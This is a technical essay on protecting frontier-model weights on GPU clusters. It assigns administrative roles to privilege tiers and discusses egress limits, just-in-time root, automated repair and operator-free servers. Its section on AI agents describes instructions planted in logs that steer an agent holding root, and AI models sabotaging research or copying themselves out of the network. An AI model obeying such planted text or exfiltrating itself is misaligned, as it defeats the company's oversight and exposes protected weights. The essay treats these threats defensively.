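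### Microsoft's tiers and planes

Microsoft designed a widely used set of tiers for Active Directory, the service that manages accounts and passwords on a company's Windows network. *Tier model for partitioning administrative privileges* separates administrators by what they manage: identities in tier 0, servers in tier 1 and users' workstations in tier 2. The model works mainly by restricting where administrators log in. A tier 0 administrator may not log in to an ordinary server or workstation, because malware there could steal her credentials and use them to take over the whole network. Someone who manages both identities and servers needs a separate account for each.

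Loder (2017), in *Securing Privileged Access for the AD Admin*, quotes the definition of tier 0, which includes everything with direct or indirect control of Active Directory. Everything in the tier counts as equally sensitive, because any part can effectively control the rest. Loder, who was a field engineer at Microsoft, warns administrators not to consider one powerful group safer than another. The inclusion of indirect control matters for GPU clusters, where administrators' access to the weights is usually indirect too.

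Microsoft now recommends these tiers only for isolated Active Directory environments. Its *Enterprise access model* replaces them with three planes. The control plane takes over from tier 0 and controls who can access what. IT staff deploy and run systems through the management plane, and the data and workload plane contains the applications and data that the business depends on. A company should prevent anyone in a lower plane from gaining control of a higher one.

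Microsoft's *Design an enterprise access architecture* puts "data stores, models, and intellectual property" in the data and workload plane. Cluster administrators run the systems that use the weights, so they seem to belong in the management plane, one step below the top. Microsoft's incident responders likewise put application servers and data in tier 1 under the old tiers.

Second-tier protection may not be enough for cluster administrators. Microsoft also says that the management plane has inherent control over business-critical assets, and that an attacker who takes it over can often reach the data indirectly. Microsoft's *Privileged access* gives the highest protection to administrators with access to most or all of a company's systems, and adds that other accounts with a high business impact may need it too. A cluster administrator may have no access to other systems, such as personnel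 records, so she doesn't fit the first group, but her account may well have a high business impact.

Microsoft therefore leaves the decision to each company. SpecterOps, a security company that maps attack paths through Active Directory, complains in *What is Tier Zero* (2023) that ambiguous guidance has to be defined before anyone can implement it. A company has to work out from the purpose of the tiers whether cluster administrators belong in the highest one.

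### The case for the top tier

The case has three premises:

1. An account's tier should match the most sensitive asset it can control, directly or indirectly.
2. A frontier model's weights are among a company's most sensitive assets.
3. Cluster administrators can obtain the weights without anyone else's consent.

If all three are true, cluster administrators belong in the top tier. Each is open to challenge.

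### Whether reading the weights counts as control

Microsoft's tiers are based on how control of one account can lead to control of others. Someone who controls Active Directory can give herself almost any other power on the network, but a copy of the weights can't be used to reset a password. One could therefore argue that the top tier should contain only accounts that can be used to gain control of others.

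Leaving these roles out of the highest tier would ignore how hard it is to recover from a theft. Loder hesitates to put an identity management system with limited rights in tier 0, because a company that loses control of it still controls Active Directory and can recover more easily. A company can't recover stolen weights, because the thief still has the copy even if the company changes every password and rebuilds every server. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral.

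Cluster administrators also have control that can spread. Root on one node can lead to others through Slurm's shared key or a monitoring agent's token, and a cluster-admin can grant access to other people. By contrast, an attacker with the account of a researcher who can read one checkpoint could steal that checkpoint, but couldn't switch off the logs or create more accounts. Microsoft wants companies to give separate attention to roles with "high intrinsic business value, but limited technical control".

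A company can protect its identity systems and its weight clusters to the same standard while giving them separate administrators. Cluster administrators don't need any power over the company's directory, so someone who steals their credentials needn't gain access to other systems, such as payroll. Keeping directory administrators away from the weights is harder. Unless the cluster has its own login system, a directory administrator can often reach the weights by resetting a cluster administrator's password or adding herself to the group that has cluster-admin.

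### Clusters without sensitive weights

Many GPU clusters hold nothing that needs this much protection. RAND excludes models whose weights aren't critical to secure, and notes that guarding particular copies is useless once a developer has published the model. Root on a cluster that serves a published model is technically as powerful as root on any other, but the weights are no reason to put it in the top tier.

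The tier should therefore be assigned to an account on a particular cluster, not to a job title. An engineer who looks after both a training cluster and a test cluster would have a top-tier account for the training cluster and a lower-tier account for the test cluster. She should never use the top-tier account on the test cluster, because someone with root there could steal the account's credentials.

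AI companies already vary protection by model. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic strengthens security when a model reaches a set level of capability. One threshold for its third level of protection, ASL-3, is the ability to give people with a basic scientific education significant help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 while still evaluating the model, because it couldn't rule out that the model needed the stronger protection.

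Caution makes even more sense during training, because a model's checkpoints may have been in storage for months by the time evaluators know what it can do. A company that waited for the results before moving its administrators to the top tier would protect the weights only after the best opportunities for theft had passed. Using the top tier from the start of any run that might produce a sensitive model would be safer.

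A cluster can also become sensitive without anyone planning it. A researcher might borrow idle GPUs on the test cluster to try out a new model, and everyone with root there could then read its weights. A written rule against this is easy to forget, so the checkpoint store should refuse requests from lower-tier clusters.

### Whether an administrator can act alone

Root on a node, Kubernetes cluster-admin and Slurm's service account can each be enough to obtain the weights on a standard cluster without anyone's approval. Hardware isolation or a rule requiring a second person's approval can change that.

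Loder describes a similar problem with Active Directory. If a company runs its directory servers as virtual machines, the people who administer the virtual machines and their storage are tier 0 administrators too. He suggests Shielded VMs, a Windows Server feature, to reduce the risk. Confidential computing offers comparable protection for an inference server, so if other people control the images and keys, those people belong in the top tier and the host's administrators can move down one. The host's administrators shouldn't move to the bottom tier, because they can still shut the service down or delete files.

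This isn't yet practical for large training runs, so a company also needs to consider approvals. In May 2025, Anthropic listed two-party authorization for access to model weights among its more than 100 security controls. It didn't say in the announcement whether the rule covers an engineer who gets root on a node to replace a failed GPU. If it doesn't, a second approval would restrict the researchers on the storage system's access list but not the administrators who have access in practice.

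RAND is more specific about how people get around approvals. From SL3, at least two people must approve any update to sensitive code, and nobody should be able to bypass this by forcing a change through, editing the files directly or exploiting a flaw in the approval tool. At SL4, a change to the code that controls access to the weights must stay open for review for a period such as 24 hours. Otherwise, an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers could propose a change and approve it overnight.

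A company can check its administrators' powers against RAND's requirement for independent layers of security. SL3 requires two layers, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. If a company counts its Kubernetes admission rules as one layer and its network limits as another, but one platform engineer can switch off both, the layers aren't independent.

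#### Whether a second approval lowers the tier

The March 2026 SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires dual authorization for critical operations on the most capable models and the keys that protect them. At least one of the two people must be a custodian with SenL-5, the highest of the draft's five sensitivity levels for staff. A company could enforce this through an approval system, or by splitting a secret so that neither person can use it alone. The draft treats the rule as particularly important because private companies can't vet their staff as thoroughly as the threat from a determined state attacker would warrant.

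The requirement implies that the second person can hold a lower level, and the SenL-4 access agreement already mentions dual authorization. A second approval could therefore justify a lower tier for one of the two people, but not for both. The US standard that the draft builds on also suggests rotating the duty to reduce the opportunity for collusion.

### Reading the weights without removing them

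An administrator who reads weights in a node's memory still has to get them out of the data centre. If the network limits outgoing data to a slow rate, removing a full copy may take years. This is a serious objection to placing administrators in the highest privilege tier, because frontier models are very large and most of the answers people need from them are small.

Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025 for this reason. They limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights, and the company's security systems can block a transfer if they detect unusual traffic. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would struggle to remove a model before being caught, even after compromising much of the company's systems. It said the work had also made it learn how data leaves its network, which helped it detect other problems.

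#### RAND's limits, worked through

At SL3, RAND would let authorised users run any code on the weights if a secure environment limits the total output, for instance to less than 1% of the weights' size per year. Its example environment sends out at most 400 kilobytes an hour. RAND reasons that a person can't read more than about 100 bits a second, or 45 kilobytes an hour. The limit is almost nine times that, though a researcher who downloaded images or data files would soon reach it.

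RAND also suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte per researcher and a fixed cap on the number of accounts, such as 50. At SL4, it calls for hardware that limits total output across all connections, perhaps to 5% of the weights' size per year.

Suppose a model takes up one terabyte at two bytes per weight, half the size of the trillion-weight example. A copy at four bits per weight would be 250 gigabytes. A thief might compress the weights further or need only part of the model, so RAND advises defenders to assume an effective size of no more than a tenth of the original, or 100 gigabytes here. The limits below are RAND's, and the times are calculated from them by division.

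| Limit on outgoing data | Total per year | Time to remove 250 GB | Time to remove 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 71 years | 29 years |
| 1 GB a month, one account | 12 GB | 21 years | 8 years |
| 1 GB a month each, 50 accounts | 600 GB | 5 months | 2 months |
| 1% of the weights a year, in total | 10 GB | 25 years | 10 years |
| 5% of the weights a year, in total | 50 GB | 5 years | 2 years |

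The quota for 50 accounts is far too high to be a safeguard on its own. Together, the accounts could send out 60 times as much as RAND's example of 1% a year. A limit on each account is weakest against the people who run the cluster. Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire to steal a model, but a cluster administrator who can run programs under their accounts, as root on a Slurm controller can, doesn't need their cooperation.

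#### Who controls the limit

The limit has to apply to the total, and cluster administrators must not be able to change it. A Kubernetes network rule is not enough because a cluster-admin can delete it, and neither is a setting on a network switch if the platform engineers also manage the switch. RAND suggests hardware such as cables with limited bandwidth, and Thiergart and colleagues also want a physical limit that still works if an attacker gets past the monitoring.

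The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly over whether such limits are worthwhile. Some considered them an extremely useful safeguard that would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Their value probably depends largely on what the cluster is used for. For a one-terabyte model, a limit of 5% a year is about 1.6 kilobytes a second. At roughly four bytes of text per token, that allows 400 tokens a second for all users combined, which might be enough for a small research team but not for a popular public service.

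Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the approach works only if the model is much larger than the outputs people need from it. They suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and combining results before sending them out. Training across several sites is harder to reconcile with the limit, because any larger transfer would have to be moved on encrypted drives, which might make such training impractical.

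#### What the limit misses

A network limit doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out, since 250 gigabytes fits on a memory card. So RAND's SL4 measures also ban phones, laptops and USB sticks from the area, and remove or seal the servers' USB ports.

An administrator could also misuse the model without removing it, by running a copy inside the cluster without its usual safety filters and taking out only the answers, which might be a few kilobytes of text. An egress limit makes large-scale theft slower and easier to catch, but it alone doesn't justify moving the role to a lower tier.

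### A top tier that keeps growing

If indirect control counts, the top tier can become very large. Loder goes through the systems connected to Active Directory: the virtual machine platform, storage, antivirus software, security logs, and the standard server image. Each adds another team of administrators, and he warns that some companies may find that everything they run is tier 0.

The same can happen on a GPU cluster. Suppose 60 people at a company have root on nodes with weights. Another eight can create pods in the training namespace, and six maintain a monitoring agent that can run commands in any pod. Ten can approve changes to Slurm's scripts, four run the company's login system and two manage the checkpoint storage. If these groups don't overlap, they total 90 people. Their computers need top-tier protection too, because malware on any of them could steal a credential.

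A tier with 90 members is hard to protect well. Security staff can't closely examine everything the members do, and managers will be tempted to grant exceptions whenever a rule delays a repair. Loder admits that guidance has little value if people find it too burdensome to follow.

Reclassifying some of these people into a lower tier wouldn't gain the company anything, because the eight support engineers, for example, could still mount the checkpoint. To shrink the tier, the company has to remove the powers that put people in it. It could move the support engineers to a separate namespace with the restrictions described earlier, and replace the monitoring agent's broad permission with narrower ones. That would take 14 people off the list without changing anyone's root access. Removing the remaining 76 would require larger changes, above all reducing the number of people with root.

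Loder asks companies whether they want five or 100 credentials in tier 0, and says he would choose five. Five may be too few for a GPU cluster that needs engineers on call day and night, but the principle of keeping the number small still applies. He stresses that the concern is how many credentials an attacker could steal, and that it shouldn't become an argument about which team is more trustworthy. When his own company first had to let another team's system into tier 0, he and his colleagues thought it would ruin their security. He later concluded that it mattered more to hold everyone in tier 0 to the same standard.

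### How many people, and with what kind of access

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to weights. Some insisted that a model can't be secure unless the number falls to about the low tens. Others thought such a reduction unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND's SL3 figures vary by type of access. Up to 100 people could run code with limited output, up to 50 could work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 20 could make copies. Each full copy would also need approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security.

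RAND's way of easing the disagreement is to let people use the weights without being able to read them directly. It describes three options for SL3:

- Users can call only functions that the security team has reviewed. A researcher could fine-tune a model by sending inputs and correction signals, and would get back results but never the weights themselves.
- Users can run their own code in an environment with limited output.
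- Users can work freely on an isolated computer or network, in a room that no electronic devices may enter or leave.

The first option requires careful review, because a harmless-looking function can leak a model. In RAND's example, a function returns a single weight on request, and someone could call it repeatedly until they had them all. RAND admits that much existing software for debugging and interpretability research needs full access to the weights and doesn't fit any of the three options.

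Root on an ordinary node doesn't fit them either, and it bypasses any interface the company builds for its researchers. The experts who saw no need to limit access to very small numbers of people may be right about users of a restricted interface, but that is a weak argument for leaving 60 people with root.

Thiergart and colleagues go further in the SL5 draft. Systems that use the weights directly would run in isolated Weight Enclaves, where nobody could use an interactive coding environment. Developers would have to test and sign all code before it entered. An engineer investigating a crashed run couldn't try out commands on the affected node, which she could do on most clusters today. Only people with SenL-5 could enter the physical area unescorted, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. A technician without SenL-5 would need a continuous escort to replace a drive.

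The draft assigns sensitivity levels according to a person's access to both the most capable models and security-critical infrastructure. A platform engineer could have a high level even if she never used a model in her job. Higher levels also cost more to maintain and demand more of the people who hold them. Staff at SenL-5 would undergo new checks every 13 months, compared with every 18 months at the lowest level. Staff at SenL-3 and above would have to report foreign contacts, those at SenL-4 and above would also have to give notice of travel, and those at SenL-5 would also accept restrictions after leaving the company. These burdens give companies another reason to keep the top tier small.

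The SL5 draft is a preliminary proposal for defending against attackers far more capable than those most companies prepare for. AI companies have publicly committed to less. Anthropic aimed its ASL-3 measures mainly at sophisticated attackers outside governments, and said in May 2025 that it still had to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders. In a 2026 post about its revised policy, Anthropic said that ASL-3 had proved feasible overall and that it had kept improving the safeguards. It also said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its original policy. Outsiders can't tell from that similarity how many people at either company have root on nodes with weights, which they would need to know to judge the risk from administrators.

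### Controllers and AI agents

Programs can hold the same powers as people. Microsoft lists service accounts alongside administrators among the identities that can change access controls and bypass protections. Loder treats any service account in an Active Directory administrator group as a tier 0 credential. That makes the server using the account a tier 0 system, and everyone who administers that server a tier 0 administrator.

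On a GPU cluster, this puts a deployment system with cluster-admin in the top tier, along with a controller that creates pods in the training namespace. The company then has to run background checks on the people who control this software, who may work in a team that has never thought of itself as administering the cluster.

An AI agent with root on a training node belongs in the top tier too, because it can obtain the weights. For example, a company might give an agent an on-call engineer's credentials, including root, so that it can investigate failed runs at night. Microsoft's access architecture already includes agents, both when they act for a user and when they act on their own under a dedicated identity.

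It is harder to say who controls the agent. A conventional controller follows its code, so a company can list the people who can change it. An agent decides what to do partly from the logs and error messages it reads. Anyone who runs a job that writes to those logs may be able to plant instructions there, including a researcher with no administrative powers. RAND lists prompts that cause a model to execute code among the ways an attacker could steal weights.

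The agent might also act against the company without any outside attacker. Thiergart and colleagues describe a distinct kind of insider threat, in which AI models try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the network. Their draft doesn't yet include measures specific to this threat, although many of its defences against states would also help. One relevant precaution is to run AI-led research experiments in confined environments outside the Weight Enclaves.

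If an agent's actions need a second approval, a person should give it. Two agents that use the same model might be misled by the same log entry, so their agreement would be weak evidence that an action is safe. The approver should also see the exact command, because the agent's summary could be wrong. It would be simpler to give the agent less power. An agent that can only view health data and restart a job exactly as its owner defined it could do much of the night-time work without any way to reach the weights.

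### A tier for each role

Three tiers are enough for a cluster that holds a frontier model. Top-tier accounts can obtain the weights or remove the controls that protect them. Middle-tier accounts can disrupt the cluster but can't reach the weights, and ordinary accounts can't do either. The table assumes standard servers without hardware isolation. If it is unclear what a role can reach, the role stays in the top tier until the company has tested it.

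| Role or power | Tier | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Root on a node that can load or fetch the weights | Top | Hardware isolation, with images and keys under other people's control; or a node cleared of jobs, files and credentials, which storage no longer trusts |
| Kubernetes cluster-admin or system:masters | Top | Hardware isolation around each pod, with a policy and keys the holder can't change |
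| Creating pods in a namespace with access to weights | Top | A separate namespace with no route to the weights, the Restricted standard and separate nodes |
| Running commands through the Kubernetes node proxy | Top | Narrower permissions that cover only metrics, logs and health checks |
| Root on the Slurm controller, Slurm's service account or the shared key | Top | Moving the weights to nodes and storage that this Slurm cluster can't reach |
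| Slurm Administrator | Top | No root on any machine in the cluster, and a test showing that the level gives no way to run programs as someone else |
| Slurm Operator | Top until tested | Strict file permissions, no root on any node, and a test showing that Operators can't promote themselves |
| Slurm Coordinator, without root | Middle | Managing only accounts whose jobs don't matter to the frontier model |
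| Approving changes to node images, GPU drivers or Slurm scripts | Top | A second approval, from someone in the top tier, that the holder can't bypass |
| Administering the company's login system | Top | A separate login system for the cluster, run by other people |
| Administering checkpoint storage | Top | Encrypting the weights before they reach storage, with keys the holder can't use |
| Servicing hardware | Top if unescorted | A continuous top-tier escort, and encrypted drives |
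| Running the hosts as a cloud provider's employee | Top, though outside the company's own tiers | Hardware isolation, with keys outside the provider's control |
| Approving images or editing the key-release policy for isolated servers | Top | A second approval, which can lower one of the pair but not both |
| Controller, deployment system or AI agent | Same as a person with its permissions | Narrower permissions that give no route to the weights |

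## Running the cluster with fewer and narrower administrators

A company can take root and cluster-admin away from most of its engineers only if the cluster keeps running afterward. Engineers have these powers because they seem to need them to replace broken parts, install drivers and find out why a training run has stopped. Most of this work requires far less authority than engineers usually hold, and little of it requires access to readable weights.

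### The authority each task requires

| Task | Least authority that suffices | Do the weights have to be there? |
|---|---|---|
| Draining a node (moving work off it and letting no new work start) | Use of a tool that drains one named node | No |
| Replacing a GPU | Physical access to one powered-off server, with no login | No |
| Updating a driver | Proposing a new node image, which someone else approves and an automated system installs | No; engineers can test it with a made-up model |
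| Diagnosing a stalled job | Reading health data, error codes and stack traces; restarting the job as its owner defined it | Usually only inside the job, out of the engineer's reach |
| Changing quotas | Editing the limits of named teams, up to a ceiling | No |
| Restoring the control plane | Full control of the control plane's machines until the repair is done | No, if the company first stops the jobs and cuts the nodes off from storage |

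A stack trace lists the functions a program is in the middle of running and normally contains no weights. A full dump of the program's memory may contain a large part of the model, so the diagnostic tool shouldn't offer one.

Access to the control plane is the hardest to narrow. Anyone who rebuilds Kubernetes from a backup of its database may be able to read the Secrets in it, including any storage keys, and can control whatever is still running. Keeping the keys outside the cluster removes part of that danger, and stopping the jobs removes much of the rest, though they must then be restarted.

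### How often repairs need a person

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, or roughly one every three hours. Automation handled nearly all of them, and only three required significant manual intervention. There may also have been a good deal of minor manual work, which that count would not include.

Newer figures from Meta support the same conclusion. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs that stopped 2.3 times a day for every 1,000 servers. Automation often handled the interruptions well, but 37 of them came from numerical errors, including corrupted results that no component had reported. Engineers traced these to seven servers, in investigations that took several hours to several days. At these rates, the hypothetical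 128-server training run would stop about once every three and a half days, and a numerical error would stop it about once every two months.

Simple responses also resolved many failures at ByteDance. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 jobs that each ran on at least 9,600 GPUs. Removing a machine that had failed a live health check resolved 33% of failures, restarting alone resolved 23%, and undoing a recent code change resolved 9%.

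*From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026) reports less impressive results on a smaller cluster of 63 servers. Automatic retries resumed training in only four of twelve cases, with a median downtime of 1.9 hours, compared with 3.3 hours for 17 manual recoveries. This is weak evidence that automation is faster, because the sample is tiny, Lablup was measuring its own product, and the faults that a retry can fix are probably the easy ones. But some manual recoveries took as long as 53 hours because the failure happened at night or on a weekend, when nobody with root was available to fix it.

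All these figures are counts of interruptions, not root logins, so a company should count its own root logins for a month or two before deciding how many people need root.

### Automated repair

NVIDIA's driver reports GPU faults as numbered codes, and a repair program can match each code to an action. Lablup's scheme calls for restarting the job after a contained memory error, resetting the GPU after a fault in the link between GPUs, and rebooting the server when a GPU loses its connection to it. An engineer doesn't have to log in for any of these actions.

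Automation works best with spare machines. ByteDance keeps enough tested standby servers to cover the number of simultaneous failures it expects 99% of the time. At Meta's interruption rate, a 128-server run would lose about two servers a week if every interruption meant one broken server, and two spares would be enough on more than 99% of days. With a spare in place, the repair can wait until morning, when more people can supervise it.

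The most common weakness of automatic restarts is that they repeat without fixing the cause. One of Lablup's jobs failed 30 times in a row this way, and other retries failed for hours because nobody had renewed the GPU licences after a hardware replacement. The program should stop retrying after a few attempts and alert an engineer.

Automation can also break far more than a person would. In June 2019, according to BTW Media, maintenance automation took down clusters that controlled Google's network in several locations, and diagnostic tools then had to compete for the remaining network capacity. A separate system should cap how many servers the repair program can remove at once.

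Like other controllers with such powers, the repair program belongs in the top tier, along with anyone who can change it. An AI agent that decides on repairs doesn't need those powers itself. Google's *AI in SRE* describes "reasoning engines" and a separate system that carries out the repair. A company that separates the two can let the agent choose from a short list of actions without giving it root.

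### Tools that perform one approved action

*Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) describes Google's approach, Zero Touch Production, which requires every change to a live system to come from automation, pass a software check beforehand, or go through an audited emergency route. People who need something that automation doesn't do use a safe proxy, a program that has the necessary privileges and uses them only in approved ways.

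On a GPU cluster, an engineer could drain a node through a proxy that accepts one node name and a reason. The proxy would check that a spare is available and that the engineer hasn't already drained five nodes that hour, then pass the request to the scheduler and record who made it. The engineer would need neither root nor a Slurm administrator level.

Czapiński and Wolafka estimated that the approach could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages in scope, and that the savings were well above the cost of adopting it. The estimate extrapolates from a sample of Google's own incident reports and covers outages, not theft. It is still relevant to protecting weights because it suggests that tools that keep people off the nodes may pay for themselves by reducing outages.

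They also illustrate why the number of engineers matters. If each engineer has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage by mistake, 14 engineers together have a chance of just under 1.4%, and 1,400 have a chance of more than 75%. On the same assumption, the 60 people with root at the hypothetical company have a 5.8% chance, and six people would have a 0.6% chance.

A proxy restricts administrators only as much as it restricts the requests it accepts. If the "reason" field ends up in a command that runs as root, or an impatient team adds a function that runs any command, anyone who can use the proxy effectively has root. Two narrow tools can also be dangerous together, as the Slurm Operator level and root on a test machine are, so reviewers should assess all of a person's tools together.

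### Just-in-time access and second approvals

Some work still requires root, but under just-in-time access nobody has it permanently. An engineer requests it on one server, for a stated reason and length of time, and a second person approves the request. The system then issues a credential that works only on that server and expires automatically. HashiCorp's *Well-Architected Framework* describes much the same arrangement for reliability engineers, with logging and a second proof of identity at login.

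*Zero Trust, Least Privilege, and Just-in-Time Access* (2025) attributes the buildup of permanent access to the difficulty of updating an employee's access automatically when circumstances change. For example, an engineer might get root for a migration and keep it after the migration ends because nobody revokes it.

Just-in-time access can greatly reduce the amount of root access that administrators hold. Sixty people with permanent root on every server have 10,080 person-hours of access a week between them. If their work requires only ten two-hour sessions a week, just-in-time access cuts that to 20 person-hours, on one server at a time. A thief who steals an engineer's password will usually get no root access until one of her colleagues approves a request.

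But temporary root gives full access while it lasts, so an engineer who has it for an hour can read any weights on the server during that hour. She can also create a second login that still works after the credential expires, which is why a server should be rebuilt after anyone has had root on it. And the people who run the approval system can approve their own requests unless someone else controls its settings.

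An approver who has approved forty routine requests will probably approve the next one without reading it. Cutting the number of requests helps more than reminding approvers to pay attention, so the company should first move routine work into tools. For the remaining requests, the approver should see the server's name, whether it still holds weights, and the exact command if there is one.

### Separating policy from daily operations

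The people who run jobs and repair nodes shouldn't be able to edit the rules that restrict them. On a GPU cluster, these rules include Kubernetes roles and admission policies, Slurm's configuration, the node images and the approval system's settings. A different group, with no login to the nodes, can maintain the rules. Someone who edits roles could give herself one, so each change also needs approval from outside that group.

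Much of the daily work doesn't involve administrators. In ByteDance's records, 17% of incidents were deliberate restarts to change code or data. A researcher can do this with only the right to restart her own job.

Job software needs similar checks. Czapiński and Wolafka want the system that starts jobs to verify that the program comes from reviewed source code, in an expected location, with reviewed settings. The company also has to withdraw approval from old versions with known flaws, as with the images for confidential computing.

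The separation is most awkward when a faulty rule blocks a repair at night and the people who can change it are asleep. The on-call engineer could have a tool that can only restore the previous version of the rules. Reviewers would have to mark in advance which versions are safe to restore, because an older one may be more permissive.

### Logs that administrators can't alter

Someone with root on a node can switch off its logging, so a reliable log has to be kept elsewhere. According to *Passive communications design* from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, a central system fetches logs at intervals from a controller in each server. The controller never starts a connection to that system, and AWS treats any attempt to connect outwards as a sign of a bug or a break-in.

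When logs are fetched, however, an intruder could delete an entry before the next collection. Sending each entry as it is written prevents this but requires an outgoing connection. For administrators' sessions, a company can avoid this choice by making everyone connect through a gateway that keeps its own recording. Root access to the server does not give anyone control over the gateway.

The gateway doesn't record what a program does if an administrator leaves it running after she logs out, so the storage system and the key service should keep records too. Google Cloud recommends logging all access to model files in storage and turning on audit logs for encryption key use. A different team should run the log system, and somebody has to read the logs. A short daily list of root sessions with no matching repair ticket is more likely to be read than millions of raw entries.

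### Fleets without operator access

AWS and Apple have gone further and removed administrators' logins. Nitro is the system underneath the servers that AWS rents out. AWS says no person or system can log in to a Nitro host or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. AWS staff, however senior, can only call a limited set of logged functions, none of which gives access to customer data. AWS (2026) says its service terms also include this restriction.

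The consultancy NCC Group reviewed the design for AWS and, according to AWS, found no gaps that would compromise these claims. An architecture review is good evidence that the design makes sense, but weaker evidence about any particular server in use.

AWS acknowledges that, in rare cases, the design prevents its engineers from debugging a subtle fault on the affected machine, so they have to reproduce it with the customer on separate hardware.

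Nitro protects customers from AWS but not from their own staff. An AI company that rents these servers may still have 60 engineers with root inside its virtual machines, and it has to restrict their access itself. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* suggests building machine images that have no interactive access, use read-only storage and accept only authorised, logged requests.

Private Cloud Compute is Apple's service for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the servers have no remote shell or debugging tools, even for serious outages. They also have no general logging system, and only log entries and measurements that Apple has specified in advance can leave them. In 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service, which had relied on Apple's own chips, would also run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google's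 data centres under the same restrictions, with the full set of protections arriving gradually over the summer.

#### How far this transfers to training

Apple built the service to protect users' requests, but a company could run its inference servers the same way to protect weights. Inference suits the approach because the program rarely changes and any server can take over from any other. The operator can restart a malfunctioning server and lose very little.

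Researchers who can't look inside a failing training run would lose far more time than an inference team with the same restriction. One ByteDance training job on 1,000 GPUs went through 28 separate runs in ten days, partly because engineers kept changing the code. A training run also carries its state forward for months, and one bad server can stop all the others.

But the argument applies only to the containers where researchers run their programs. Researchers need to inspect those programs, but they don't normally need access to the host underneath, with its kernel, drivers and disks. A company could remove remote login from the hosts, much as AWS has, and still let authorised researchers open sessions in their own jobs. Those researchers, who already have permission to use the weights, could still read them, but the 60 people who look after the machines could not.

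### The maintenance sequence

An engineer who repairs a server often does need root on it. She can have it safely if the server no longer has any weights or any way of getting them. The order of the steps matters:

1. The repair program drains the server. A standby takes its place, the training job resumes from its last checkpoint, and the scheduler sends no new work to the drained server.
2. The storage system, key service and orchestrator stop accepting the server's credentials. They enforce this at their own end, because root on the server could undo a local change. The job that has moved elsewhere gets new credentials, since the old ones may still be on the server. The program also deletes Slurm's shared key from it.
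3. The program clears the disks and cuts the power. A restart alone isn't enough, because data can stay in memory through one. If the company encrypted the drives from the start, it can destroy the key, which makes everything on them unreadable at once. Otherwise it has to erase the drives fully or remove them.
4. A separate service checks the records of the earlier steps and gives the engineer root on that server for a fixed time. The server starts from a maintenance image, on a network with no route to the weights.
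5. When she has finished, the service withdraws her access. An automated system erases the drives again, reinstalls the firmware and system image from a trusted source, and issues the server new keys.
6. The server runs a test job with a made-up model. If it passes, the storage system and the scheduler accept it again.

If the program cleared the disks before revoking the credentials, a leftover process could fetch the checkpoint again. If it granted root before clearing the memory, the engineer could read what was left there. Apple builds part of step 3 into its servers, which encrypt their data under a new random key at every reboot and never keep the old one.

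Step 5 is the hardest to do thoroughly. Someone with root may be able to alter the firmware in a network card or drive, and the change survives reinstalling the operating system. The company should compare firmware with approved versions and replace any part it can't check. If a failing drive no longer accepts an erase command, the company has to destroy it rather than return it to the manufacturer.

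All this takes time, but the training run can use a spare server in the meantime. If the hypothetical cluster loses a server every three and a half days and each repair takes a full day, an average of 0.3 servers out of 128 are out for repair at any moment, so two spares will usually be enough.

### Faults that appear only while the model is loaded

Some faulty servers work normally once their workload is removed. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) explains that training strains hardware so much that it can expose defects that factory stress tests would probably miss. It cites Google's estimate that silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong results without reporting an error, occurred every week or two during Gemini's training. An engineer may therefore reasonably argue that she has to examine the server with the model on it.

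A job can often continue after a failure without anyone knowing the cause. When a ByteDance job hung during an evaluation, software compared stack traces from all the machines and found six machines whose traces differed from the rest. It removed all six and restarted the job using standby machines. Several days of background testing then showed that two of the six removed machines had defective processor cores in their GPUs.

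Engineers can also find many faults with a substitute model. In ByteDance's test, every machine loads a model with the same structure as the real one but with preset weights, performs one training step on fixed input and reports its output. A machine whose output differs by even one bit is faulty. Meta's engineers run identical training on individual servers and compare the results. These tests can strain a server much as the real model does without putting the secret weights on it.

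If the substitute doesn't trigger the fault, software can replay the real job. ByteDance's method divides the machines into groups twice, in different ways, and runs a cut-down version of the job on each group. With 24 machines, the group that fails might be machines 12 to 15 in the first division and machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 in the second, which identifies machine 13 as the faulty one because only it is in both. Nobody has to log in while the method runs, but it assumes a single faulty machine, which is the usual case in ByteDance's experience. Only 1.23% of failures in the large jobs needed this method.

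Occasionally the evidence of a fault is in the weights themselves. Salpekar and colleagues traced one fault to 32 neighbouring weights, out of two trillion, that had suddenly jumped to enormous values. They used the position of those weights to identify the server that held them. A tool could report the position and rough size of such outliers without printing ordinary weights, provided it limits how many it reports.

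A small number of faults will still require an engineer to open a session on a live server. Each of these sessions gives her access to the weights, and the company should treat it that way. A top-tier colleague should watch throughout, and the gateway should record the session and limit how much data can leave.

### Approval at night

A second approver is easy to find during the day but harder to find at night. Czapiński and Wolafka assume that a healthy on-call rotation has 14 people, with two on duty at a time and teams at two sites. A company with five platform engineers can't staff that, and if it makes two of them approve each other's requests every night, they will soon be reviewing those requests half asleep.

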